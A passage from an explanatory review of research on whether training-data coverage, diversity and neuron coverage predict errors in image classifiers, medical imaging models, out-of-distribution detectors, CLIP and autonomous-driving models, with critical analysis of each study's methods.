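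One reason is that SDCC gives each pair the same weight, regardless of how many images contain it. The share of uncovered images did rise with every increase in rotation, from 2% to 32%. However, any quantity that increases with the angle, including the angle itself, would show the same relation to accuracy.

Accuracy also fell on covered images, from 0.96 to 0.21. At 45 degrees, about three quarters of all errors were on images whose pairs had all occurred in training. None of the four features records rotation directly. If the rotation angle had been a feature, every rotated image would have counted as uncovered.

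The result also depends on the learned map. In early experiments without it, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotating a digit hardly changes its loop or brightness. The map alone was not enough. When they counted every image in a region as uncovered if any image in that region was uncovered, the accuracy gap between covered and uncovered images at 45 degrees shrank from 0.31 to 0.16. At 75 and 90 degrees, accuracy was slightly higher on the "uncovered" images. The pairs that helped predict errors may have been those combining a digit with a region. A rotated 7 in a region with no upright 7s probably resembles some other digit. But a component in use can't compute such pairs, since it doesn't know the correct digit.

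Cody and colleagues then compared a network trained on 9,000 digits at 15 degrees with one trained on 12,000 digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. On 30,000 test digits at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the wider training set reduced uncovered images from 1,337 to 232, and accuracy rose from about 73% to 85%. Coverage can't explain most of this gain. Even if the first network had classified all 1,337 uncovered images correctly, its accuracy would have risen by only about three percentage points. The second network also had more training images, and some of them were at 30 degrees, one of the test angles. Some of the test images were probably in its training set too, because the study made only 10,000 images per angle.

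Cody and colleagues continued training the upright network on uncovered images alone, but its accuracy at 60, 75 and 90 degrees did not improve. Mixing uncovered images into a random sample made training less efficient than using the random sample alone, although adding images from the same regions of the map did help. In Katragadda, Cody and colleagues' *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), a method that weights a model's uncertainty by missing combinations performed about as well as standard ways of choosing which examples to label.

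### Satellite images and tables of measurements

*Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, by Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, summarises a 2021 experiment in which Erin Lanus and colleagues trained models to detect aircraft in satellite images. A model trained on 21,151 images lost accuracy on a second set of 10,849, while a model trained on the smaller set lost none on the larger. Kuhn and colleagues argue that SDCC could have predicted this surprising result. It illustrates well why size is a poor substitute for coverage, but it comes from a single pair of datasets, and a score with no predictive value would have a 50% chance of picking the direction in which accuracy fell.

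Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, looked for a more general link in six datasets about wine, rice, yeast, cars, tumours and a balance scale. They split the test examples into those a classifier got right and those it got wrong, and measured how many combinations of feature values in the training data were missing from each group. They took a large difference between the groups as a sign that coverage predicts error. They also tried metric learning, which transforms the features so that examples of different classes lie further apart. They tested combinations of two, three and four features on each dataset, which gave 18 cases. The best of three metric-learning methods increased the difference in 10 cases, left it about the same in 5 and reduced it in all 3 rice cases.

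The comparison is seriously flawed because the two groups differ in size. The rice test sets have 762 examples, and a classifier with 92% accuracy gets about 701 right and 61 wrong. Even if errors were random, a training combination that occurs in 1% of examples would have a 54% chance of being missing from the 61 wrong examples and a less than 0.1% chance of being missing from the 701 right ones.

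Cody and Freeman's results fit this explanation. The difference grew as accuracy rose, and it was close to zero only for a classifier with 48% accuracy, which had about as many right examples as wrong ones. Comparing the wrong examples with equally large random samples of the right ones would remove the problem. The metric-learning methods also used the labels of the test examples, which developers wouldn't have for new inputs.

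### The dispute over neuron coverage

Other researchers measure coverage inside the network. A neuron is a unit that computes one number from its inputs, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 reduces the number of neurons that exceed it from four to one, and coverage falls from 67% to 17%.

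*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced the measure by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a test runs. A test can't reveal a fault in a line it never runs. But as Dola and colleagues point out, every input to a neural network runs the same components, so an inactive neuron has still been run, unlike a skipped line.

A high score can also be too easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and reports that testers can still find faulty behaviour after reaching full coverage. In *DeepXplore*, by contrast, all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

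Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, questioned the evidence that high coverage helps find faults. Earlier studies had often raised coverage by adding adversarial images, which are altered to cause errors. Li and colleagues argued that these tests found so many errors because the images were designed to cause them, not because coverage was high. In their first experiments with natural images, the number of errors in a test set did not correlate with its coverage.

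Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the effect of deliberately raising neuron coverage (NC). They modified two attack algorithms by adding a term that rewards activating more neurons, and generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of successful attacks, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The experiment shows that neuron coverage is a poor target for generating tests. The experiment is weaker evidence about natural test sets, and the researchers "do not claim that NC is useless".

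*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven coverage criteria with the number of faults that test sets revealed, across six combinations of model and dataset and five test set sizes (210 configurations in total). Separating the sizes matters because larger test sets usually reach more neurons and reveal more faults. The study concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

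Defenders of coverage have replied in several ways:

- *Different faults.* Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, confirmed that coverage-driven testing finds fewer defects than gradient-based attacks, which calculate how to change an input to cause an error. But retraining a network on gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven testing had found, so the two methods seem to find different defects.
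- *A different kind of coverage.* Cody and colleagues write that their digit results "clearly falsify" the finding of no correlation on natural images. This doesn't answer Li and colleagues, whose claim was about activity inside the network. Cody and colleagues argue that measuring the data is equivalent to measuring the network's input layer, but two of their four features come from the correct label, which the network never receives as an input.
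- *A better formula.* Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept that existing criteria correlate little with the quality of tests. Their replacement, called NLC, measures how widely the outputs of each layer vary and how they vary together.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC can fall when testers add tests. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the score only when it rises, but then the final score depends on the order of the tests. In the example, it is 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if they come last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order changed the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't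 use it to decide when to stop.

The most recent test, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), extends the dispute to open language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5. To separate errors from novelty, it compared inputs that cause errors with inputs altered by noise. The inputs that cause errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones. Coverage reflected variety much better, rising with the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and with the diversity of their categories in 30. Using coverage to guide the search for errors increased the number found by only a few percent. Neuron coverage therefore seems to detect whether inputs are new or varied, but not whether the model handles them correctly.

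### Input distribution coverage and the number of faults

Dola and colleagues use input distribution coverage, which counts combinations of autoencoder-learned features rather than neurons. They report correlations of 0.99 to 1 between this score and the number of misclassified test images in datasets of digits, clothing and small photographs.

The design of the test makes such correlations between coverage and errors almost inevitable. The researchers divided the range of each learned feature into 20 intervals. The first test set contained the images in the first interval, and each later set added the images in the next one. Because each set contained all the previous ones, neither its coverage nor its number of errors could fall. Even if a classifier made errors on a random 2% of images, the number of errors would rise along with coverage, as would the total size of the image files, because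 each set contains more images.

The experiment shows that errors occurred throughout the range of each feature, since nearly every interval added some. To find out whether coverage predicts faults, testers would still have to compare test sets with the same number of images but different coverage.

### Diversity and chest X-rays

In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) compared measures of a training set's diversity with the resulting model's performance. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

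The first experiment used MorphoMNIST, a version of MNIST with digits that are thinned, thickened, broken or swollen. Models trained on nine different training sets had AUCs between 0.989 and 0.994, and repeated training runs varied by up to 0.003, so there was little difference in performance for any measure to predict.

The second test used PadChest, a public collection of chest X-rays taken with two makes of scanner. The task was to detect a collapsed lung.

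| Training data | Images | Positive cases | FID | Vendi score (pixels) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86,460 | 306 | 0.57 | 2.96 | 0.796 |
| Women | 42,823 | 110 | 2.81 | 3.09 | 0.762 |
| Men | 43,625 | 196 | 2.86 | 2.75 | 0.813 |
| Philips scanner | 43,047 | 270 | 9.82 | 2.87 | 0.652 |
| ImagingDynamics scanner | 43,413 | 36 | 13.17 | 2.56 | 0.546 |

The Vendi score estimates the effective number of distinct images in a dataset from how similar they are to one another. None of the measures computed only from the training images or the patients' data, including the Vendi score, had a rank correlation with AUC above 0.4. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) correlated more strongly with AUC. FID measures how far the training images are from a reference set, in this case the test images, so it is closer to a measure of distribution shift than of diversity.

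The diversity of meaning in the radiologists' reports had the highest correlation, 0.8. But that measure rounded to 0.52 for all five training sets, and with only five sets a random ranking would reach a correlation of 0.8 or more about 7% of the time. The number of positive cases also varied from 36 to 306, which could account for much of the difference in AUC.

The radiology resident Sourget and colleagues interviewed considered the scanner the main source of diversity in chest X-rays. Yet adding images from a second scanner led to a shortcut. In the training data, 0.63% of Philips images showed a collapsed lung, compared with 0.08% of ImagingDynamics images. A model can therefore lower its training error by recognising the scanner rather than signs of a collapsed lung.

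The model trained on all the data had an AUC of 0.796 overall, but only 0.636 on Philips images and 0.525 on ImagingDynamics images. The overall figure is higher because it also compares images from different scanners, and 74 of the 77 positive test cases came from Philips. A rule that gave every Philips image a high score and every other image a low one would reach an AUC of about 0.73.

The model trained only on Philips images scored 0.666 on ImagingDynamics images, better than the model that had trained on them. That comparison includes only three positive cases, so it is weak evidence that the extra data did harm. The gap between the overall AUC and the AUC within each scanner is stronger evidence of the shortcut, because it also appears among the 74 Philips cases.

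A coverage check would not have found the problem. The training data include scans with and without collapsed lungs from both scanners, so every pair of scanner and diagnosis is covered. The shortcut arises because the proportion of scans showing a collapsed lung differs between the scanners. Developers could look for it by calculating the AUC separately for each scanner.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

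An out-of-distribution detector scores each input individually for familiarity while the component is in use, and raises an alarm if the score is below a threshold. The simplest method uses the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any class. Others measure how far the input is from the nearest training examples in the network's internal features, or check whether patterns of activity across the network's layers are typical.

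Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested how much such detectors depend on a network's training method. They took 56 networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet photographs but with different methods, and tested each with 21 detectors on eight sets of images whose subjects were not among the ImageNet classes. AUC here is the probability that a detector rates a familiar image as more familiar than an unfamiliar one.

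Krumpl and colleagues found that a more accurate classifier also makes a better detector, as many developers assume, but only up to the accuracy of the standard network, about 76%. Below that level, detection improved with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38, while above it detection declined very slightly, with a correlation of −0.08. Some modern training methods, such as blending pairs of images, narrow the range of the network's confidence, which makes familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart.

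The combination of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUC, more than either one alone and second only to the type of unfamiliar image, at 34%. SCALE, the detector with the best average rank, did very well on the standard network but much worse on some others. Detectors based on distances or feature statistics were more consistent across networks. Developers who retrain a component with a new method therefore need to test its detector again, even if accuracy has improved.

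A good detector of unfamiliar inputs can be useless for finding errors on familiar ones. The table shows average AUCs for three detectors.

| Detector | Correct familiar images vs unfamiliar | Misclassified familiar images vs unfamiliar | Correct vs misclassified familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Distance to nearest examples | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
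| GRAM (activity across layers) | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

GRAM is among the most reliable methods for recognising new kinds of object, but it is no better than chance at finding the network's mistakes. The highest class probability is good at finding mistakes, but it often fails to distinguish a misclassified familiar image from an unfamiliar one. A pedestrian detector might therefore need both kinds of monitor.

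These tests use new classes of object, so the network is always wrong on the unfamiliar images. Under covariate shift, such as nightfall, the network may still be right. Krumpl and colleagues' results don't show how well an alarm would predict errors in that case.

Most of a monitor's alarms can also be false when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar and the monitor flags 90% of them and 10% of familiar ones, about 8% of its alarms are for unfamiliar inputs.

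### What a correlation with errors can establish

A correlation can show that a score ranks datasets or inputs roughly by their errors, for the models and changes tested. Developers can rely on that correlation only if the test sets are the same size, there are enough of them to rule out chance, and the features were chosen before anyone saw the errors. The score should also add to what developers already know. On the rotated digits, for example, it would have to predict which of two sets rotated by the same angle is harder.

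Even a strong correlation between coverage scores and accuracy doesn't prove that raising the score will reduce errors. Suppose companies that film in more kinds of weather also label their images more carefully. Coverage and accuracy would rise together, but a company that added carelessly labelled images of snow might gain nothing. To separate the two causes, researchers need to change the coverage while keeping the labelling, the number of images and the training method the same.

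A score that correlates with the number of errors may also be a poor measure of risk, because a few misses on wet nights can matter more than many during the day.

Gaps in the data may be harmful even if a coverage score does not correlate with errors. The score may use the wrong features, or the models may perform too similarly to rank. If a coverage check shows that the data has no wet nights, developers can film some and count the misses to measure the error rate in those conditions directly.

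## Experiments that vary the training data of image and driving models

To test whether more varied data reduce errors, researchers have to change only the variety. Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector start with 100,000 images of dry days, add 100,000 images of wet nights, and find that the detector misses fewer people on dry nights. The improvement may come from the added variety or from the doubled number of images. To separate the two, the developers would train one copy of the model on 100,000 images of dry days and another on 50,000 images of dry days and 50,000 of wet nights. They would then test both on dry nights, which neither dataset includes.

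Many studies can't separate the effect of diversity from that of quantity, because a new source of data nearly always adds more images. If researchers keep the total fixed, each image of a wet night replaces one of a dry day, and the experiment measures only the net effect of the exchange. The choice of test also matters. If a detector trained on images of wet nights is also tested on them, an improvement shows that it learned that condition from examples. This is useful, but it doesn't show that variety prepares a detector for new conditions.

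### ImageNetV2 and the source of CLIP's robustness

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, had been a standard test for almost a decade when *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced a second test set, ImageNetV2. It contains 10,000 photographs from the same website and period, labelled by the same procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. Newer models lost slightly less than older ones, although they should have lost the most if years of tuning to the old test images had caused the drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, since they could restore the original accuracy by keeping only the easiest candidate photographs.

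Much of the accuracy drop came from how the two test sets were matched, which relied on how often workers agreed with an image's label. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020)
remeasured these agreement rates and corrected for statistical bias. Only about 3.6 of the 11.7 percentage points they examined remained unexplained.

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, but CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million web images and their captions, loses only 6. To compare models of different accuracy, researchers use effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the new test minus the accuracy that ordinary ImageNet models with the same original score would reach. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues found that

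expected new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%.

A model with an original accuracy of 75% should therefore reach about 63%. If it reaches 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness advantage: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the training objective, which rewards matching each image to its own caption. Earlier studies had shown that training on random subsets changes accuracy but not effective robustness, which ruled out the number of images. To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained models on the same photographs with either captions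 or class labels. The captions added no robustness. They concluded that CLIP's more diverse training distribution was the main cause. Their experiments are stronger evidence against the other four causes than for diversity, because the image collections they compared differ in many ways besides diversity.

Adding sources doesn't reliably increase robustness. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six web sources and found that no source was best on every test. Stock photographs gave the best results on sketches, while images from Reddit gave the best effective robustness on objects in unusual positions and settings. When they trained a model on 7.5 million images from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, its effective robustness was between those of models trained on 15 million images from either source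 alone. It was still between them when they used all 30 million images. Changing the proportions of the two sources moved effective robustness smoothly from one source's level to the other's.

Mixing sources therefore gave less robustness on any one test than training on the better source alone. A mixture can still make sense for developers who don't know which shift they will face, because it does better on each test than the worst source. They can also estimate the effect of mixing before training on the mixture, because averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gave about the same robustness as training one model on both.

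### Web-scale models and familiar images

CLIP's training data are so broad that images meant to test it on something new may resemble images it was trained on. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images most similar to the test images and found that performance did not drop significantly. However, removing near-copies of a test sketch leaves millions of other sketches in the training data, so the model has still been trained on that kind of image.

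Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that at least 6.4% of the images in that reduced dataset were still renditions (drawings, paintings and similar depictions). They trained classifiers to separate renditions from photographs and set strict thresholds to keep each group pure. They then trained the same CLIP model on four datasets of about 57 million images each. The table shows average accuracy on test sets they had cleaned in the same way.

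| Training data | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random web images | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Because the model and the number of images stayed the same, the exchange of images must have caused the difference. It more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by only about one point. Training on more photographs did not close the gap. At every training-set size from 4 million to 57 million images, a model trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as one trained on the same number of random web images. The extra photographs still helped somewhat, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given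 accuracy.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results for another kind of shift. An older benchmark, ImageNet-C, adds blur, noise and compression to photographs, but web collections already contain many such images. *LAION-C* therefore uses six distortions that should hardly ever occur online, such as rebuilding an image from small unrelated pictures or covering it with stickers. The study compared 58 vision models with 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers in a laboratory. The best models matched the best person on three distortions and did much better on the other three, although people beat every model on the strongest version of one of them.

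The two results are compatible because distorted photographs keep some of the detail of ordinary ones, while a line drawing may keep none of the texture a model has learned to use. Li and colleagues also found that models and people often failed on different images, and they suspect that the models use background pixels. A high score on their benchmark may therefore depend on cues that would mislead a model elsewhere.

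### New combinations of familiar conditions

A detector may have seen wet roads and night scenes in training, but not wet roads at night. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied this problem with simple images that vary in two labelled features, such as the colour and identity of a digit. Each feature has n values, which gives n² combinations, and each value appears in k combinations during training. The network then has to identify the values of both features in combinations it did not see during training.

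Adding more images of the same combinations did not make the networks reliable on new ones. With three values per feature and each value appearing in only one combination, the researchers raised the number of images from 7,500 to 30,000, and further for some datasets. Accuracy was nearly perfect on familiar combinations but still 60 to 80% lower on new ones. This is the least favourable setting possible. If every red digit is a 3 and every 3 is red, a network can identify the digit from its colour alone, and adding more such images will not correct this.

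Training on more combinations improved accuracy on new ones. When training covered less than about 10% of the combinations, networks relied on shortcuts and did no better than chance. With 25 to 75% covered, they reached 60 to 80% accuracy, and with more than 75% they exceeded 90% on most datasets. These figures are optimistic because Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its score on the test combinations.

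They also proved that a network could generalize from far fewer combinations. If it represents each combination internally as the sum of one vector per feature value, and these vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the rest. With ten values per feature, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. In the experiments, however, networks trained from scratch developed this additive structure only after seeing most of the combinations. Large pre-trained models partly had this structure and did better, but they also improved as the researchers trained classifiers on more combinations.

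Variety in pre-training may matter less if developers then train the model further on their own task. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023), Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues pre-trained models on a quarter of the ImageNet classes with four times as many images in each, for the same total. After further training on photographs from wildlife cameras, these models were as robust as those pre-trained on all the classes. The number of pre-training images had the largest effect on robustness. This is consistent with the experiments with new combinations, because the number of classes is only one kind of diversity, and the later training supplied examples of the actual task.

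### A driving study with five factors

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, varied the conditions in driving more systematically. Their February 2026 study describes each condition by five factors:

- *scene:* rural or urban;
- *season:* spring, summer, autumn or winter;
- *weather:* dry, rain or snow;
- *time:* day or night;
- *other road users:* cars or animals.

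These allow 96 combinations, though some, such as snow in summer, are hardly realistic. The researchers trained models to imitate recorded steering, then let them drive in VISTA, a simulator that builds scenes from recordings of real drives. Because each steering decision changes what the camera shows next, small errors can build up, as they would on a road. The researchers tested each condition with 100 runs of up to 200 steps, or just under seven seconds, each. A run succeeded if the car completed it without a failure such as a collision or leaving the road.

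The study compared a simple fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. All three learned from 14 recordings of rural roads with cars on dry summer days. In other conditions, their average success rates were 36.9%, 40.4% and 57.2%, respectively. When the transformer instead received features from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, large models pre-trained on other images, its average rose to between 84.0% and 88.5%. Giving the transformer 16 frames instead of one reduced its average to 49.2%.

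Across the models, moving from rural to urban roads and from day to night each reduced success by about 31%. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10%, and rain by 7%. Testers can't predict the effect of combined changes from the effect of each change alone. Changing both scene and time of day reduced success by only 29%, while some combinations of season and darkness reduced it by more than 80%.

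The most direct test of diversity used the BLIP-2 features. Mallak and Maalouf trained the same type of model on one, two or three domains, their term for driving conditions. The first was rural summer days, the second added rural summer nights, and the third added urban summer days. All three domains were dry, with cars as the other road users. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Test condition | One domain | Two domains | Three domains |
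|---|---|---|---|
| Rural summer day, dry, cars (original) | 100% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Urban summer day, dry, cars | 60.6% | 70.1% | in training |
| Urban summer day, rain, cars | 80.7% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| Rural summer night, dry, animals | 86.2% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Rural spring day, dry, animals | 99.3% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| Rural winter day, snow, cars | 99.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |

Success on urban roads rose from 60.6% to 70.1% with the second domain, even though that domain contained no urban roads. Chance could explain the rise, because with 100 independent runs per condition, the difference would have a standard error of up to 6.7 points. Success on rainy urban roads improved only with the third domain, which included urban roads. Success on rural nights with animals fell after the model trained on rural nights, although a coverage count would suggest an improvement.

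The study doesn't report how many recordings each of these three models was trained on, so extra data may have contributed to the gains. The conditions may also differ in ways their labels don't describe. The model trained on one domain did worse on urban roads by day than at night, when it succeeded in 84.8% of runs. Since VISTA replays real drives, the daytime recordings may contain harder roads.

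The results also show that the number of cells covered is only loosely related to performance. Three domains cover only 3 of the 96 cells, yet the model trained on them succeeded in at least 85.7% of runs in every condition reported for it. Its pre-trained features probably made up for much of the missing coverage, because BLIP-2 had been trained on far more varied images than those in the driving recordings.

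### Targeted collection and scale

Mallak and Maalouf also concluded that exposure to difficult conditions can partly replace a larger dataset. The transformer in this comparison used no pre-trained features.

| Training condition | Recordings | Average success in other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rural autumn day, dry | 1 | 51.5% |
| Rural spring day, dry | 5 | 45.4% |
| Rural winter day, snow | 5 | 50.9% |
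| Rural summer day, dry | 5 | 52.4% |
| Rural summer day, dry | 14 | 57.2% |

One autumn recording gave better results than five spring recordings, so recording conditions can matter more than having five times as many recordings. With the season held fixed, adding recordings improved results by 4.8 points. The study's main reported gain of 11.8 points compares five spring recordings with fourteen summer ones, so both season and quantity changed.

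The evidence that hard conditions are especially valuable is weaker. With the same number of recordings, winter training gave a slightly lower average than summer training. When only one factor changed, winter training reached 97.95% and summer training 65.48%, but that comparison may be uneven. Of the 16 conditions in the study's test of several domains, only one differs in a single factor from a snowy winter day with cars, and it merely replaces the cars with animals. Summer training was tested on switches to urban roads and to night.

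Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) provide stronger support for targeted collection in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They kept the total at 2 million driving examples while increasing the number from two rare situations, and measured the average distance between the model's planned path and the human driver's.

| Situation | Examples in training | Path error |
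|---|---|---|
| Lane changes near side roads | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining a main road from a side road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

The largest increase cut the error for lane changes by 32.9% while replacing less than 1% of the dataset. Across all situations, Zheng and colleagues found that error falls in proportion to X^(−0.188), where X is the number of examples. At that rate, achieving the same cut through general collection would require (1/0.671)^(1/0.188), or about 8.3 times as much data, which means almost 17 million examples instead of 2 million. This comparison is rough because the rare situations may not follow the average trend.

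A smaller path error does not guarantee safer driving. When the researchers let the models drive in simulation, the safety score rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 examples, while path error continued to fall. They suggest that further safety gains may depend more on the mix of situations in the data than on the amount of data.

Larger datasets did help with some situations that training left out. Zheng and colleagues removed two of their 23 types of driving situation from the training data, one of which was steering around an obstacle on a motorway. A model trained on 50,000 examples had a larger path error in that situation than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million examples, the gap had largely closed. The larger dataset probably contained more varied examples of fast driving and of steering around obstacles, so this experiment doesn't separate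 the effect of quantity from that of diversity.

### Augmentation and synthetic images

Augmentation creates more training images by altering existing ones, for example by changing the lighting or viewpoint. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) reports an experiment that varied the number of altered views and the number of environments separately. With 10 altered views of each situation, going from 100 to 10,000 environments raised a robot's success rate under a changed camera angle from 27% to 43%. With 10,000 environments, going from 5 to 20 views raised it from 38% to 48%. New environments therefore helped even when the training data already included altered views. Each increase also added images, so part of the gain may come from the number of images rather than their variety.

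Augmentation works best when developers know in advance how the inputs will change. Li and colleagues trained one of their models further on more than 336,000 images with the six LAION-C distortions. Its average accuracy on those distortions rose from 57% to 88%, but its accuracy on undistorted images fell from 99.8% to 99.2%, so it made four times as many errors on them. The gain does not measure how well the model handles other distortions, and the researchers advise against training on the images except for analysis.

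Developers can also fill gaps in training data with synthetic images. Ramanujan and colleagues included synthetic images among their pre-training sources and found that the type of image mattered much less than the number. Their models later trained on real photographs, so the result doesn't show that a detector could learn to work on wet nights from synthetic images alone.

### Shortcuts and conflicts between kinds of robustness

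Adding a new source of training data can make a model worse if the labels are distributed differently in that source. *When More is Less* (2023) reports experiments with chest X-rays from four collections and nine diagnostic labels. In 43% of the settings, a model trained on images from two hospitals had lower accuracy on its worst group of patients than a model trained on images from one, even though the second hospital made the training data more like the test data. When the labels are distributed differently between hospitals, a model can learn to recognise the hospital rather than the disease, as the model in Sourget and colleagues' study apparently did with the scanner. A model trained on data from a single hospital can't use this cue. Balancing the data removed the problem in some cases but not all.

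*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses a model in which the size of the effect can be calculated. Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds using two cues, the bird and the background. Each cue has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the average signal is 1 for the bird and 2 for the background. The background is therefore the stronger cue, but it points to the wrong answer in 5% of images. A classifier that uses only the bird is right 84% of the time, whether or not the background is misleading. The best classifier for images whose background always agrees with the label is right on 98.7% of those images but only 9% of images with a misleading background. Its average accuracy across all the images is still 94%, compared with 84% for the bird-only classifier, so training for average accuracy favours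 using the background.

Adversarial training, which adds images altered to cause errors, can strengthen or weaken such a shortcut. In the simplest case, the attack moves every cue by the same amount towards the wrong answer. A shift of 0.5 removes half of the bird's signal. If a share ζ of images has a background that agrees with the label, the background's average signal is (2ζ − 1) × 2. At ζ = 0.95 this is 1.8, and the shift removes only 28% of it, so the background gains importance. At ζ = 0.6 it is 0.4, and the shift removes all of it. Wang and colleagues' full analysis agrees with this simplified calculation. It found that training on such attacks reduced reliance on the shortcut when the correlation was moderate, but when the correlation was strong, it did so only if the real cue was easier to read. Wang and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data but did not test photographs.

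Tests on real images also show a conflict between resisting attacks and handling difficult inputs. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) used difficult natural images to compare ordinary CLIP with versions trained to resist attacks. The models classified images, outlined objects and answered questions, and the attack-resistant versions did worse in most cases. A developer who adds adversarial images to protect the pedestrian detector from tampering should therefore test it again in rain and at night.

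More data alone gives limited protection against attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images and found that robustness levelled off as the data grew. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets resisted attacks better than models trained on far more data. Because the models also differed in size and training method, the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the data.

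### Model capacity

A model also needs enough capacity to learn the additional conditions. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared driving models built on a smaller and a larger image network. Once the datasets were large, the larger model's lane keeping, lane changes and turns improved faster as more data was added. A small model may therefore gain little from new data that could help a larger one.

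Mallak and Maalouf suggest limited model capacity as one reason why performance got worse in some conditions when they added domains. They did not repeat the experiment with a larger model to test this. If the larger model had not shown the same declines, capacity would have been the likely cause, but if it had, a shortcut or chance would have been more likely.

The design of a network can matter as well as its size. *CLIMP* (2026) describes a model that replaces CLIP's transformers with Mamba, another type of network. On one of five tests with unusual images, it did better than a CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data. Its average advantage over the best transformer trained for comparison was only 2 points across all five tests, so the single result overstates the benefit of changing the design.

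In a car, the time available for each decision limits the size of the model. BLIP-2 features gave the highest average success in the driving study, 88.5%, but took about 2.4 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. DINO features gave 84.0% and took about 0.04 seconds, during which the car travels roughly half a metre.

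## Experiments that vary the training of simulated agents and robots

A component that steers a car or moves a robot arm partly determines its own inputs, because each action changes what the camera shows, whereas a pedestrian detector has little influence on which image it receives next. A steering component's training data can include every situation that a good driver gets into and still lack the situations that the component's own mistakes produce.

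### Errors that lead out of the data

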